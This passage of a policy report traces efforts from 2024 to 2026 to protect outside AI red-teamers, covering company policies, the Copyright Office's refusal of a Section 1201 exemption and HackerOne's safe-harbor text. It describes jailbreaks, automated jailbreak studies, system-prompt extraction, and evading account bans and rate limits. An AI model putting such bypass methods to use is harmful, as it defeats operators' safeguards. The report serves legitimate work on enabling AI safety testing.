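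Meta became less open about its models over the next year. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta's score in the transparency index fell from 60 to 31 out of 100, and that the company published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model at the time. Stricter and newer questions may account for some of the fall. The score measures disclosure rather than the treatment of researchers, but testers who do not know how a company trained a model, or which risks it has already checked, have to spend more time working out where to look.

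### Cohere

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models mainly to businesses, made no promise about lawsuits. But its usage policy allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks", a broader permission than Anthropic, Google or Meta gave. The permission covered the model's behavior, which the other three companies' rules mostly left out, and was not limited to academics.

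Cohere's written permission for adversarial attacks would have helped testers in a dispute. A company that has given such permission can hardly sue a customer for breach of contract over an attack, and it would struggle to argue that the access was unauthorized under the CFAA. Cohere had therefore given testers much of the protection that the legal safe harbor was supposed to provide, without using the term.

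The conditions were strict, however. Testers had to immediately report outputs that broke the usage policy, and could use them only to document the attack "in a responsible manner". It was unclear whether a student who ran 5,000 prompts and got 400 forbidden answers had to stop and report each one or could send a single file at the end of the day. The restriction on use could also have blocked valuable work, because researchers often go beyond documenting successful attacks and use them to train filters that catch similar ones.

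Cohere did not mention accounts in the note, and the 2024 review found no appeals process. An automated system could therefore have suspended a tester's account for work the policy allowed, and the tester would have had no guarantee that an employee would read an appeal.

There is less evidence about what Cohere did later. It was one of seven companies, along with Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, that declined to take part in the 2025 index, and Wan and colleagues did not score it. They reported some companies' reasons without naming the companies. One said that its team was too busy, and another that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The second reason would fit Cohere, but it would fit several of the others too. Declining to fill in a questionnaire on 100 subjects is also weak evidence of a company's view of safe harbors.

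### Midjourney and Reid Southen

Reid Southen, the artist among the paper's authors, works for film studios. In late 2023 he tested whether Midjourney's image generator would reproduce copyrighted characters from films. Some of his prompts named a film. Others were much vaguer, such as a request for "animated toys", which produced recognizable characters from *Toy Story*. In January 2024 he and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, published the results in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. They concluded that generative AI had a "visual plagiarism problem".

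The vague prompts were the more revealing part of the test because someone who asks for toys, unlike someone who asks for Darth Vader, may not know that the image could infringe a copyright. If they put the image on a product, a studio could bring a claim against them over a character they never requested. Users needed to know about this risk, but Midjourney had no bounty or safe harbor for the person who found it.

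This work led to the repeated and costly suspensions of Southen's accounts. Longpre and colleagues report that he got no warning or explanation.

The 2024 review is inconsistent about whether Southen could appeal. Its table gives Midjourney full credit for an appeals process, but in the introduction Longpre and colleagues cite Southen's article as evidence that companies had suspended researchers without "an opportunity to appeal". Midjourney may have added the process later, or may have had a formal process that didn't help Southen. Either way, the table's credit is weak evidence that a suspended researcher could get an account back.

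Midjourney changed its terms around the same time. According to Longpre and colleagues, the company added penalties for research like Southen's, including suspension and legal action. In the terms they quote, Midjourney threatened to collect its losses from anyone who knowingly infringed intellectual property and said it might also ask a court to make that person pay its legal fees.

This language does not mention research, and Midjourney could say it was aimed at people who sell copied images. The company was also facing wider criticism over copyright, so Southen's work may not have been its only reason for changing the terms. But a researcher had good reason to feel threatened. Testing for infringement means knowingly requesting images that may infringe, and if a studio used the published results to sue Midjourney, the company could try to recover its losses from the researcher.

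Midjourney had a legitimate interest in stopping users from copying film characters, since a court might hold it responsible for the copies. That could justify blocking the prompts or warning the user. Banning Southen mainly stopped him from documenting the results and seems to have done little to reduce the legal risk, because other customers could still type the same prompts.

Southen publicized his findings, which probably brought them far more attention than a private report would have. In the press report on the letter, Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance said that without a proper channel for reports, researchers could have an effect only through "'gotcha' moments" that embarrassed a company. He thought this narrowed the range of problems people investigated. For example, a small bias in how a generator depicts nurses takes hundreds of images and a chart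 to show, so it is less likely to draw attention than a striking picture of a copied film character.

Disney and Universal took the same issue to court in June 2025, when they sued Midjourney for copyright infringement, and Warner Bros. Discovery sued that September. The complaints included images of the studios' characters that Midjourney had generated, so the studios relied on much the same method as Southen. The lawsuits confirm that he was investigating a commercially and legally important question, but his work may not have prompted them, since the studios could easily have run such tests themselves. A studio can also withstand losing a few accounts and pay lawyers if Midjourney threatens it, which an individual artist generally cannot.

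Midjourney's published policies offered researchers little by 2025. Wan and colleagues gave it 14 points out of 100, with no points on the seven questions about monitoring a model after release, which include legal protection for researchers. The company had not submitted a report, so the team searched its official pages, and an AI agent ran a second search. A zero therefore means that the team found no adequate public statement.

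### Inflection

Inflection made Pi, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation. In 2023 it called red teaming "the engine at the heart of our evaluation framework" and said it used both its own safety staff and outside experts it commissioned. The 2024 review found that Inflection offered no bounty or legal safe harbor to people it had not commissioned. Pi also had no public API, so an outsider running a large test would have had to type the prompts into the chat window or automate the website.

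Inflection was the only developer in the review to earn any credit both for explaining blocked prompts and for allowing appeals, so a researcher who lost an account had somewhat more recourse there than at Anthropic or Google.

On 19 March 2024, two weeks after the letter was published, Microsoft announced that it had hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Most of the staff went with them. Inflection kept operating but switched to selling AI systems to businesses. Because most of the people who could have answered the letter had left, the absence of a new policy at Inflection is not evidence either way about whether it agreed with the proposal.

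### Why companies held back

The best account of the companies' reasons is the June 2024 memo by Klyman and colleagues. They described companies that were waiting for the government to compel them and legal teams that were risk-averse, "especially when there is no legal obligation" to offer a safe harbor.

The memo names none of these companies. They may include some of the six developers, OpenAI, or companies outside the 2024 review. The memo also asked Congress to legislate, which was a reason to emphasize the point, since a voluntary solution would have weakened the case for a law. Still, the campaign had begun by calling for voluntary promises, and it would have been more convenient to report that companies were making them.

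A cautious company lawyer could reasonably object that a safe harbor gives up legal claims in advance, against people the company has never met and for tests it cannot predict. If a researcher caused serious harm, the company might have to argue in court about whether its promise applied. The benefits would mostly go to other people or to the company's safety team, while the legal department would have to handle any dispute. A company that acted alone might also attract more testing than its competitors and so look less safe. A law that applied to all companies would remove that disadvantage, which may be why some preferred to wait.

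Stanford HAI published the campaign's February 2025 brief with a summary that gives a less charitable explanation. It states that few companies help outside researchers test their systems, "for fear of exposing flaws in their products". This may be true of some companies, but the 2024 review on which the brief relies examined only policies, not motives. A company whose engineers welcomed reports of flaws could have the same policies because its lawyers were risk-averse.

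The brief also states that no major developer "currently" offered comprehensive protection. That was a reasonable conclusion about the seven companies in early 2024, but the review was almost a year old when the brief came out, and Inflection had by then become a different kind of company.

### What the 2025 transparency index measured

The 2025 index is the most useful later comparison because it includes a question about safe harbors. Wan and colleagues scored each of the 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, based on its flagship model. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, wrote their own reports. The team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and Midjourney. Two team members scored every question separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. The companies could then dispute their scores, and this process raised the average by almost ten points.

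The index is not independent of the campaign. Klyman, Kapoor, Longpre, Bommasani and Liang worked on both, and the index team cites the safe harbor paper as one source for its questions on monitoring. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the index, the team had finalized the scores by then, he did no further work on the index, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

A bigger difficulty is that the safe harbor question measures whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators, not how well the policy protects them. The team wrote in its scoring notes that such a policy should cover AI flaws as well as software security, and should not depend on the company's sole discretion. Anthropic's policy met neither condition, but the company still got the point. The notes also allow credit for a clear description of a company's protections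 "or lack thereof", and Anthropic had made clear that its safe harbor excluded model testing.

A company could therefore earn the point by stating in one sentence that it offers researchers no protection. This makes sense in an index of transparency, because researchers are better off knowing the rules, but it means the score doesn't measure how many companies have safe harbors.

The paper combines this question with six others, on bug bounties, disclosure policies, security incidents, misuse incidents, work with governments and user feedback. IBM got all seven points, OpenAI five, Anthropic four, Google three and Meta two, while Midjourney, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek got none. The paper does not list every company's result on this question alone.

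OpenAI, like Anthropic, must have received credit for its safe harbor statement. Anthropic's four points were for its disclosure policy, safe harbor statement, handling of security incidents and work with governments. Wan and colleagues report that OpenAI scored on only two questions where Anthropic did not, and only one of those, on bug bounties, is in this group. OpenAI's five points must therefore be the same four plus the one for bug bounties. The totals for Google and Meta don't show whether either company received credit for a safe harbor statement.

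The 2025 edition of the index does not show whether Anthropic, Google, Meta or Cohere has introduced the appeals process for account suspensions that the 2024 review found missing. Earlier editions included questions about whether companies justified their enforcement decisions and allowed appeals. The 2025 edition replaced these with questions about how often companies enforce their usage policies and whether the rules vary by region.

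### The seven developers compared

The clearest changes since 2024 are in programs the companies control. Anthropic added a safety bounty and research credits, and Google added credits and an AI bounty. These help researchers whose plans match what the company wants to fund. The legal promise changed much less, at least at Anthropic, where the 2025 wording still excluded the research the letter was about.

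The table below shows each developer's position in early 2024 and its latest documented position. Entries from 2025 may be out of date. The last column gives each developer's 2025 index score, out of seven, for post-release monitoring.

| Developer | Early 2024 | Latest position, with its date | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbor newly extended to research on model issues | Main disclosure policy has no safe harbor, though the earlier promise may remain on the bounty page; public safety bounty (2026) | 5 |
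| Anthropic | Safe harbor for security research only, at its sole discretion | Same limits, with model testing expressly excluded; safety bounty and research credits (2025) | 4 |
| Google | Security bounty, no safe harbor | AI bounty that excludes jailbreaks; research credits (2025) | 3 |
| Meta | Safe harbor for privacy and security flaws, at its sole discretion; downloadable model | Downloadable model and research credits; safe harbor result unclear (2025) | 2 |
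| Cohere | Adversarial tests allowed on conditions, no legal promise | Declined to take part in the index (2025) | Not scored |
| Midjourney | No safe harbor; published appeals process | No credit for any safe harbor statement (2025) | 0 |
| Inflection | No safe harbor; published appeals process | Most staff left for Microsoft; company turned to business customers (2024) | Not scored |

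## Attempts to protect researchers by law

Several companies had told the campaign that they would change their policies only if the government made them. By then, some of the campaigners were already seeking legal protection, mainly by asking the US Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201, the ban on bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The office refused in October 2024. It found that the ban probably did not apply to the campaigners' research, and that the obstacle was instead the companies' control over accounts.

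### The three-yearly review

When Congress passed the ban in 1998, it recognized that a lock can block lawful uses of a work as well as piracy, so it required a review every three years. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, gathers evidence on proposed exemptions and consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Register then advises the Librarian of Congress, who decides. The first review, in 2000, produced two exemptions. In 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen, including the renewal of one for good-faith security research.

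The final rule, in the Federal Register (2024), requires petitioners to show that the ban will more likely than not hinder their lawful use of a particular class of works within the next three years. The Register of Copyrights also weighs several factors, including the ban's effect on research and the effect of bypassing locks on the market for the works. Even for a valuable and lawful project, petitioners must show that the ban is the obstacle, and this requirement decided the AI case.

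An exemption protects people only from claims under the ban. A tester who had one could still face a lawsuit for breach of contract or a charge under the CFAA.

### From bias to trustworthiness

The request began in the summer of 2023, when Jonathan Weiss of a company called Chinnu filed a short *Petition for New Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*. He asked for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He wanted to limit the exemption to people who could show that their main aim was to find and address bias. They would also have to protect personal data and work with developers on the problems they found.

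Weiss did not identify any particular lock or any project that the ban had stopped. The official form allowed petitioners to add such details later, but he submitted nothing in the first round of comments and did not take part in the hearing, so other people had to make the case.

HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council took up the proposed exemption for research on AI bias and asked for a much broader one that would also cover other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. They argued that the existing exemption for security research might not protect someone who made a chatbot discriminate by race, since that might not count as a security flaw. The council first called this work "alignment" research, but switched to "trustworthiness" after the academics who joined the case pointed out that the latter term was broader and more common.

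The council's draft covered "good-faith testing or investigation of bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". It required researchers to work in a setting designed to avoid harm and to use the results mainly to make the system more trustworthy. The council copied most of these safeguards from the security exemption.

It also copied a condition that did not suit AI services. Researchers had to work on a device they had lawfully acquired, or on a computer system whose owner or operator had authorized the work. Someone who buys a car and examines its software can meet that condition. But a chatbot runs on its developer's servers, so an uninvited tester would usually have needed the developer's permission, even though the exemption was meant for people who lacked permission.

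### The academics' evidence

Klyman, Longpre, Kapoor and other academics joined the case on 19 March 2024, two weeks after the 2024 letter came out. They filed in the last of three comment rounds and attached the letter and the 2024 paper. Klyman, Longpre and Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council met with the Copyright Office that August.

*Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the summary of that meeting by the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers, lists the barriers they thought might count as locks. These included losing an account, limits on how many requests an account can send, and filters that block prompts or answers.

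Advocates of legal protection had two main examples of barriers that had affected research. Midjourney had repeatedly banned Reid Southen's accounts. *Masterkey*, a study of automated jailbreaks, left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main tests because repeated attempts led to account suspension. It included only a small experiment on Ernie.

The academics and the council cited the letter's signatures, of which there were at least 350, as evidence of wider deterrence. But the signers had objected to account suspensions and legal risk in general, so their signatures did not show that Section 1201 had stopped anyone.

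The academics and the council also wanted the Copyright Office to say so explicitly if the barriers they had listed were not locks under Section 1201. Such a statement would be more modest than an exemption, but researchers could cite it if a company threatened them.

### Supporters and opponents

The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the exemption in a letter of 15 April 2024. It argued that good-faith research on harmful AI outputs should have the same protection as security research, and acknowledged that the existing exemption "may not be sufficiently broad". Its support mattered because violations of Section 1201 can be crimes. Senator Mark Warner wrote in May that the security exemption should cover safety flaws, including bias and other harmful outputs. He also wanted any exemption to include clear signs of good faith.

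The opponents came mostly from the entertainment industry. They included trade groups for film studios, record companies, news publishers and video game makers, as well as the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. ACT, an association of app developers, also objected. None of the seven developers in the 2024 review opposed the request in its own name. Google had been a founding member of the Hacking Policy Council, although that does not prove it supported this request.

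The DVD and Blu-ray groups feared the exemption would cover far more than chatbots. Manufacturers were adding AI to televisions and disc players, so someone might claim to be studying the AI while breaking the copy protection on films. ACT thought policymakers should settle the rules for such a new technology elsewhere.

The opponents' best argument was that the researchers had not identified a digital lock they needed to break. Steven Englund, who represented the film, music and game groups, made this point at a hearing on 17 April 2024, where Longpre was one of nine panelists (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4*, 2024). Englund said that if fear of violating a company's terms was stopping projects, "nothing else is going to matter", because the Copyright Office could not protect anyone from the consequences of breaking a contract.

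NTIA (2024) supported an exemption and wanted to drop the condition about lawfully acquired devices and authorization, because researchers did most of this work without the operator's permission. But it agreed with the opponents that account rules and rate limits were probably not locks under Section 1201. It thought the section covered only some of the research, such as certain jailbreaks.

NTIA also answered Englund by arguing that breaking a company's terms may carry a much lower penalty than violating Section 1201, so a researcher might accept the first risk but still be deterred by the second. The Copyright Office had accepted similar reasoning for security research in 2021. The argument is sound, but it helps only if Section 1201 applies to the research.

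### Why the Register refused

Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, recommended against the exemption on 18 October 2024 in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). She first narrowed the request to generative AI offered as an online service, since all the evidence of obstacles concerned such services. This narrowing removed most of the worry about disc players.

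Perlmutter called the researchers' work valuable and found it probably lawful under copyright law. If it involved any copying that might infringe, she thought all four fair use factors would favor the researchers. But she did not think they had shown that Section 1201 was the obstacle, and she examined each of the supposed locks.

At the hearing, Geiger had described a researcher who loses an account while testing for discrimination and opens another with a new username and password, and perhaps a new email address and credit card. Perlmutter accepted that a login system is a typical lock, but found that the researcher has not broken it, because the new password is genuine. Most district courts that had considered the question had held that using valid login details, even without authorization, is not circumvention. Breaking into the login system itself would be different. Perlmutter added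 that Section 1201 does not cover people who return after a ban, but that this finding was not an endorsement of them.

NTIA had reached the same conclusion. Otherwise, it explained, anyone whose account an online service had suspended, for any reason, might violate Section 1201 by opening another, and an ordinary dispute with a website could become a criminal matter.

The Hacking Policy Council had said that researchers could get around rate limits by waiting longer between requests or by changing the internet address they sent them from. Perlmutter replied that waiting complies with a limit, and that OpenAI's own documentation shows customers how to do it. Changing addresses was less clear. She cited a 2016 case in which a court rejected a claim over a website that blocked traffic from certain providers. People could still reach the site through other providers, so the block did not effectively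 control access.

Perlmutter distinguished three kinds of safeguards: separate filters that check prompts and answers, hidden instructions that developers add to each prompt, and training that makes the model less likely to give harmful answers. A lock, in the statute's sense, requires a user to supply something, such as a password, to get in. None of these safeguards has such a requirement, and a "near infinite variety of prompts" gets through them. She also doubted that a jailbreak bypasses a safeguard in the legal sense, because the system processes it like any other prompt. An attack that adds a string of seemingly random text to a prompt came closest, but she was not convinced that it qualified.

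Perlmutter then considered the evidence that Section 1201 had deterred people. After Midjourney suspended him, Southen had opened two more accounts and finished his project, and there was no evidence that the company had threatened him with a Section 1201 claim for doing so. She noted that the 2024 paper gave no source for its statement that such suspensions cost hundreds of dollars. The *Masterkey* team had not said that it would have evaded Baidu's restrictions if doing so had been legal. It had also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

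Perlmutter was also unconvinced by the paper's evidence of legal danger. The paper cited the security researchers' earlier request for an exemption, but that request concerned different work and different evidence. It also cited OpenAI's hacking accusation against *The New York Times*, which had no clear link to Section 1201. Its use of Weiss's petition was circular, because the Hacking Policy Council was citing the paper in support of that petition. Perlmutter wrote that filing a petition cannot itself be evidence of harm.

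The council had objected that the Copyright Office had not required lawsuits or threatening letters as proof in earlier reviews. Perlmutter agreed that such proof was not always necessary. But she found the lack of any concrete example significant when it was doubtful that a company could win such a claim.

Perlmutter also quoted the 2024 paper, which had argued that companies should protect researchers' accounts because "legal safe harbors still do not prevent account suspensions". She took this as evidence that an exemption would not solve the researchers' problem. Her reading was reasonable, although the paper meant that researchers needed both legal protection and protection from account suspensions.

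Finally, the Register of Copyrights argued that an exemption could do harm. If the office exempted one group from a ban that did not apply to them, people might conclude that everyone outside the group was breaking the law. The Librarian of Congress accepted her recommendation against the exemption, and the final rule took effect on 28 October 2024.

### How much protection the refusal gave

Supporters of the exemption still welcomed part of the outcome. HackerOne titled its response *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law pointed out that researchers threatened with a Section 1201 lawsuit might now have grounds to call the threat bogus. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, said in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* (Alger, 2024) that good-faith researchers no longer needed to fear using the techniques Perlmutter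 had discussed.

Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, wrote that Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act was "unlikely" to apply, and she repeatedly limited her findings to the evidence before her. Courts may give her reasoning weight, but they do not have to follow it. An exemption would have been a firmer defense for the people it covered.

The protection is strongest for researchers who open new accounts or exceed rate limits, since Perlmutter and NTIA agreed about both. It is weaker for some jailbreaks. NTIA gave the example of tricking a model into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions its operator wrote. NTIA thought this would be circumvention, because copyright may protect the prompt and the operator has trained the model to keep it secret. Perlmutter disagreed, based on the evidence she had.

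NTIA's argument seems stronger for extracting a system prompt than for testing a chatbot for hate speech. Extracting the prompt gives the user a text that the safeguard was there to hide, whereas a user who gets a chatbot to write something offensive already had access to the chatbot and has not unlocked anybody's existing work. Researchers may have good reason to read system prompts, which can explain why a chatbot favors one political view, but they have the least assurance that Section 1201 allows them to extract these prompts.

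As a fallback, NTIA had also suggested interpreting the existing security exemption to cover some research on biased or harmful answers. Perlmutter declined. Nobody had asked for this in the way the procedure requires. The security exemption also has the same condition about lawfully acquired devices and authorization, so even a generous reading would have done little for uninvited testers.

Some researchers seem to have feared Section 1201 specifically. Boucher, an independent researcher who had lost an account on an AI platform, wrote on his blog that learning about the statute had made him "extremely reluctant" to do similar red teaming anywhere. His post is closer to the evidence Perlmutter wanted than a signature on an open letter is, because he names the law and describes how it affected his plans. But it is only one person's report, and losing his account would also have deterred him.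 If Perlmutter is right about the law, Boucher mainly needed better legal information, which her findings partly provided.

### What it meant for the campaign

The refusal weakened the campaign's claim that Section 1201 was a real danger to AI researchers, because a government office had examined the evidence from Longpre and colleagues and found it insufficient. But the same office concluded that "contractual terms of service and their enforcement by the platforms" restricted the research. This conclusion was close to the central claim of the 2024 letter, and it strengthened that claim because it came from an official who had also heard from opponents.

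It also changed the value of the promises the campaign wanted from companies. If Section 1201 claims would probably fail anyway, a company's promise not to bring them protects researchers less than previously thought. The company also gives up little by making that promise, so it has one less excuse to refuse. Promises to waive conflicting terms and protect accounts became more important, because no exemption from copyright law could provide either.

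The refusal was still in force in December 2026, because the 2024 rule covers three years and runs until October 2027. Perlmutter invited researchers to try again in the next review if they could show that Section 1201 itself was hindering them. The best evidence would be a company's letter threatening a researcher with a claim under the section, or a project that a team had dropped on legal advice about it. Her findings may have made such evidence harder to obtain, since researchers who accept them have less reason to drop a project.

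A new request limited to system prompts might do better, because NTIA already accepts that Section 1201 can apply to them. But Perlmutter wrote that she would have "significant reservations" about an exemption that researchers could use on other people's servers without a legal right to access them. Each prompt uses the operator's computing power, and she worried about the effect on free and low-cost services. An exemption useful to uninvited testers would have to overcome both that objection and the lack of evidence.

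### The Justice Department and Congress

Perlmutter suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act. HackerOne had already asked the Justice Department in April 2024 to extend its 2022 charging policy to AI research. This would have reduced the risk of prosecution under the CFAA, a risk that a Section 1201 exemption would not have affected.

The department's position was inconsistent. That same month, its computer crime section urged the Copyright Office to protect research on bias and other harmful outputs. The department could have given such research some protection itself, without a three-yearly review, by changing the definition in its own policy. It does not appear to have done so, and HackerOne still had doubts about the wording in 2026. The 2024 letter to the Copyright Office is evidence of what the department's specialists thought, but it does not bind prosecutors.

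One of the two proposals Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre made to Congress in their June 2024 memo was to add a bounty program for AI safety flaws to the annual defense bill. The program would not have protected someone who tested a chatbot outside it.

Their other, more ambitious proposal was to add generative AI to the research safe harbor in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, the Senate bill that had adopted the Knight Institute's text on social media research. That text also barred claims for breach of contract, so it would have addressed the company terms that Perlmutter had no power to change.

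The bill's drafters had written it for public posts and advertisements, so covering private conversations with a chatbot would have required more than adding a reference to AI. A developer could also have obeyed the law and still closed a researcher's account, unless Congress had restricted technical barriers as well. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when that Congress ended without passing it.

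## Standard wording for company safe harbors, 2025 to 2026

On 28 October 2024, the day the rule refusing a copyright exemption took effect, the campaign's organizers held an online workshop with security and legal specialists. Over the next 15 months, some participants turned the 2024 proposal into wording that any company could adopt. HackerOne produced the version that companies can now switch on, which it offers as part of a paid service.

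### The October 2024 workshop

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton organized the workshop with Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems. The speakers included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that many of them wanted more legal and technical protection for outside evaluators, and shared procedures and terms.

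Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind was a penetration tester, paid by companies to break into their systems, before he moved to machine learning. His old job had rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, but he knew of none for AI. If a flaw is in a model that other companies have built into their products, it is unclear whether to tell only the developer or those companies too. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said that developers also lack an agreed way to know which outside evaluators to trust on which subjects.

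The lawyers focused on terminology. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne uses "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from the world and "AI safety" to mean protecting the world from AI systems. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council wanted the law to explicitly mention bias, toxicity and other harmful outputs. He also asked for real examples of research that legal risk had discouraged. The Register of Copyrights had found such examples lacking ten days earlier.

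### The 2025 paper

In March 2025, 34 authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Shayne Longpre and Ruth Appel, a Stanford researcher, were joint first authors. The 2024 paper's authors were almost all from universities and nonprofits, but this group also included people from companies that run disclosure programs, such as Cohen and Dane Sherrets of HackerOne and Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd.

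*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* proposes legal language for developers to adopt. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarizes the main promise, which is that a company should refrain from legal action if there is "no evidence" that the researcher violated its rules of engagement. The company would publish these rules in its disclosure policy, along with an exception from liability for people who follow them. Longpre and Appel also asked companies that accept only reports of security flaws to consider accepting reports of safety and trustworthiness flaws. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Longpre said that AI flaws outside traditional security had no safe harbor. This overlooked OpenAI's 2024 promise on model issues.

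The "no evidence" condition is more favorable to researchers than the 2024 proposal, under which they were expected to justify their conduct in court afterwards. Under the newer version, a company needs some sign of a violation before it acts. A researcher with incomplete records would benefit most. But the company would still assess the evidence first, and a suspicious legal department can usually find some sign of a violation.

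The paper also dealt with two common contract terms, bans on "reverse engineering" and on "automatic data collection". A company could read either one broadly enough to forbid most testing. Cohen and Sherrets repeated this concern in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*.

The researcher's duties changed little. Researchers still had to avoid harm, protect privacy, stay in scope, and give the company a chance to fix a flaw before publishing it. The paper added a standard way to show compliance. Its flaw report form records the system, the time of the test, the steps for reproducing the flaw, and the company policies that the model's behavior violates. The completed form is useful evidence if a company later questions a researcher's good faith.

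Longpre and Appel recommend that reports of harmful outputs also state how often those outputs occur. A safe harbor then has to allow enough testing to measure that frequency. A company that wants such figures cannot sensibly keep a rule like Anthropic's, which permits only the minimum steps needed to prove that a flaw exists.

The main reason for a common form was that one flaw often affects several companies' models. Reporting it to all of them creates a legal problem, because a researcher who has promised one company confidentiality may break that promise by warning another. The paper proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive each report and pass it to everyone affected. If companies accepted reports on those terms, researchers would no longer have to choose between obeying the first company's rules and warning the others.

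Some of the authors have since built part of this system. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) introduced FLARE-AI, a website that prepares one report for many recipients. At its launch on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration, and only a few organizations had agreed to receive reports directly. The site asks about child sexual abuse material in the first step and directs the person to the authorities instead of accepting the material. This helps people avoid committing a crime when they report a flaw, but it does not protect them if the test itself was illegal.

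Longpre and Appel also wanted companies to accept anonymous reports, which would help researchers who hope to work for those companies. But a developer can probably search its records for the reported prompts and find the account that sent them. A researcher who later needs the safe harbor would also have to prove that the anonymous report was theirs.

The paper kept the 2024 demand for account protection. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes the paper as calling for legal and technical safe harbors against lawsuits and "punitive account bans".

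### HackerOne's text of January 2026

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a short statement that its customers can add to their programs. HackerOne's documentation lists the 2025 paper and the June 2024 memo by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre among the recommendations the text is "aligned" with. Two HackerOne employees helped write the 2025 paper, so its citation is not an independent endorsement. Still, the citations show that the campaign's work had reached the people who draft such terms for companies.

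The definition in HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* closely follows the Justice Department's 2022 definition of good-faith security research, with some important changes. It covers research into "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". "Unintended outcome" includes racist answers, bad medical advice and other model behavior, whether or not they count as security flaws. "Potential" protects a tester who looks for a flaw and finds nothing. HackerOne also dropped the requirement that testing be the tester's sole purpose, which should help a journalist who wants a story as well as a fix.

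The definition is narrower in one respect than HackerOne's own definition for security research. Both require the researcher to use the results mainly to promote security or safety, but the security version includes benefits to a whole class of devices or services, while the AI version mentions only "the AI system, or those who use such AI system". An artist who tests whether an image generator copies other artists' work is mainly helping people who may never use it. A hostile company could argue that this research did not qualify, though a sympathetic one would treat the copying as a safety flaw in the system itself.

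HackerOne gives examples of conduct that may not be in good faith, such as withholding findings until the company pays or copying a system to create a competing product. The second example addresses a complaint in the 2025 paper, since it leaves researchers free to reverse engineer a system to study it. At the workshop, Carlini had described attacks that steal parts of a commercial model. An academic who did this to expose the weakness would probably qualify, but a tester employed by a rival developer might find it harder to.

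Taking sensitive data is another of the examples, which leaves some doubt about tests of whether a chatbot has memorized people's phone numbers. Still, HackerOne's wording is softer than the 2024 ban on intentionally seeking other people's data. Researchers are supposed to contact the company before doing anything that might not fit the definition, but the wording doesn't cover what to do if the company never answers.

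A company that adopts HackerOne's statement declares good-faith AI research to be "authorized activity". The 2024 clause mentioned only the CFAA and similar state laws. HackerOne's statement names no statute, so it should also help under foreign laws that depend on the owner's permission. It also corrects a mistake in the 2024 clause, which authorized only "security research".

The company then promises not to sue, even if the researcher bypassed technical protections. This covers Section 1201 without naming it. The company also promises not to "report" the researcher, presumably to the police or prosecutors. The 2024 text did not include this second promise. But HackerOne left out the 2024 promise not to threaten legal action, so a company could make such a threat over research it had declared authorized and still claim to have kept its word.

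Like the 2024 text, HackerOne's statement exempts the research from conflicting terms of service and usage policies "on a limited basis". The exemption does not clearly cover the disclosure program's own rules, and many programs restrict automation. According to pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), 131 of 590 programs on the platform prohibited automated tools, 198 discouraged them or urged caution, and only two explicitly allowed them. Companies generally wrote these rules to keep scanners from overloading their websites. But a researcher who needs 5,000 answers from a chatbot will also use a script, so they should first ask whether the rule applies.

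If someone else sues the researcher, the company will "take steps to make known" that the research was in good faith. This is nearly the same promise as in 2024, with two new conditions. The researcher has to request it, which lets them decide whether the company's involvement would help. And the company has to act only to the extent that it has the information, so a company that kept poor records could meet its obligation by doing very little.

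The statement covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so, like the 2024 text, it does not bind the developer of a model built into the company's product. Suppose a hospital adopts it for an appointment chatbot that runs on another company's model, and a researcher finds that the chatbot gives Spanish speakers worse advice about when to see a doctor. If the researcher used only the hospital's website, the risk from the developer is lower because they have probably never accepted its terms. The risk rises if they repeat the test through their own account with the developer to find out whether the model is at fault.

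The promises also apply only to research "reported to us while this program is active", so a researcher who finds nothing should probably still send a short report. One who spends three months on a study could lose the protection if the company closes its program in the second month. This is a real possibility, since pwnkit counted 135 of the 590 programs as paused, and HackerOne does not define "active" in the statement. The condition also fits poorly with HackerOne's advice on security research, where it says that tying protection to submitting a report creates uncertainty about everything the researcher did before.

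### The three texts compared

| Question | 2024 model text and paper | 2025 paper, from published summaries | HackerOne's AI statement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges good faith? | Not the company alone, according to the paper; the model text names nobody | Company should not act without evidence of a violation; no judge named | Not specified; HackerOne's guidance on security research rejects a decision by the company alone |
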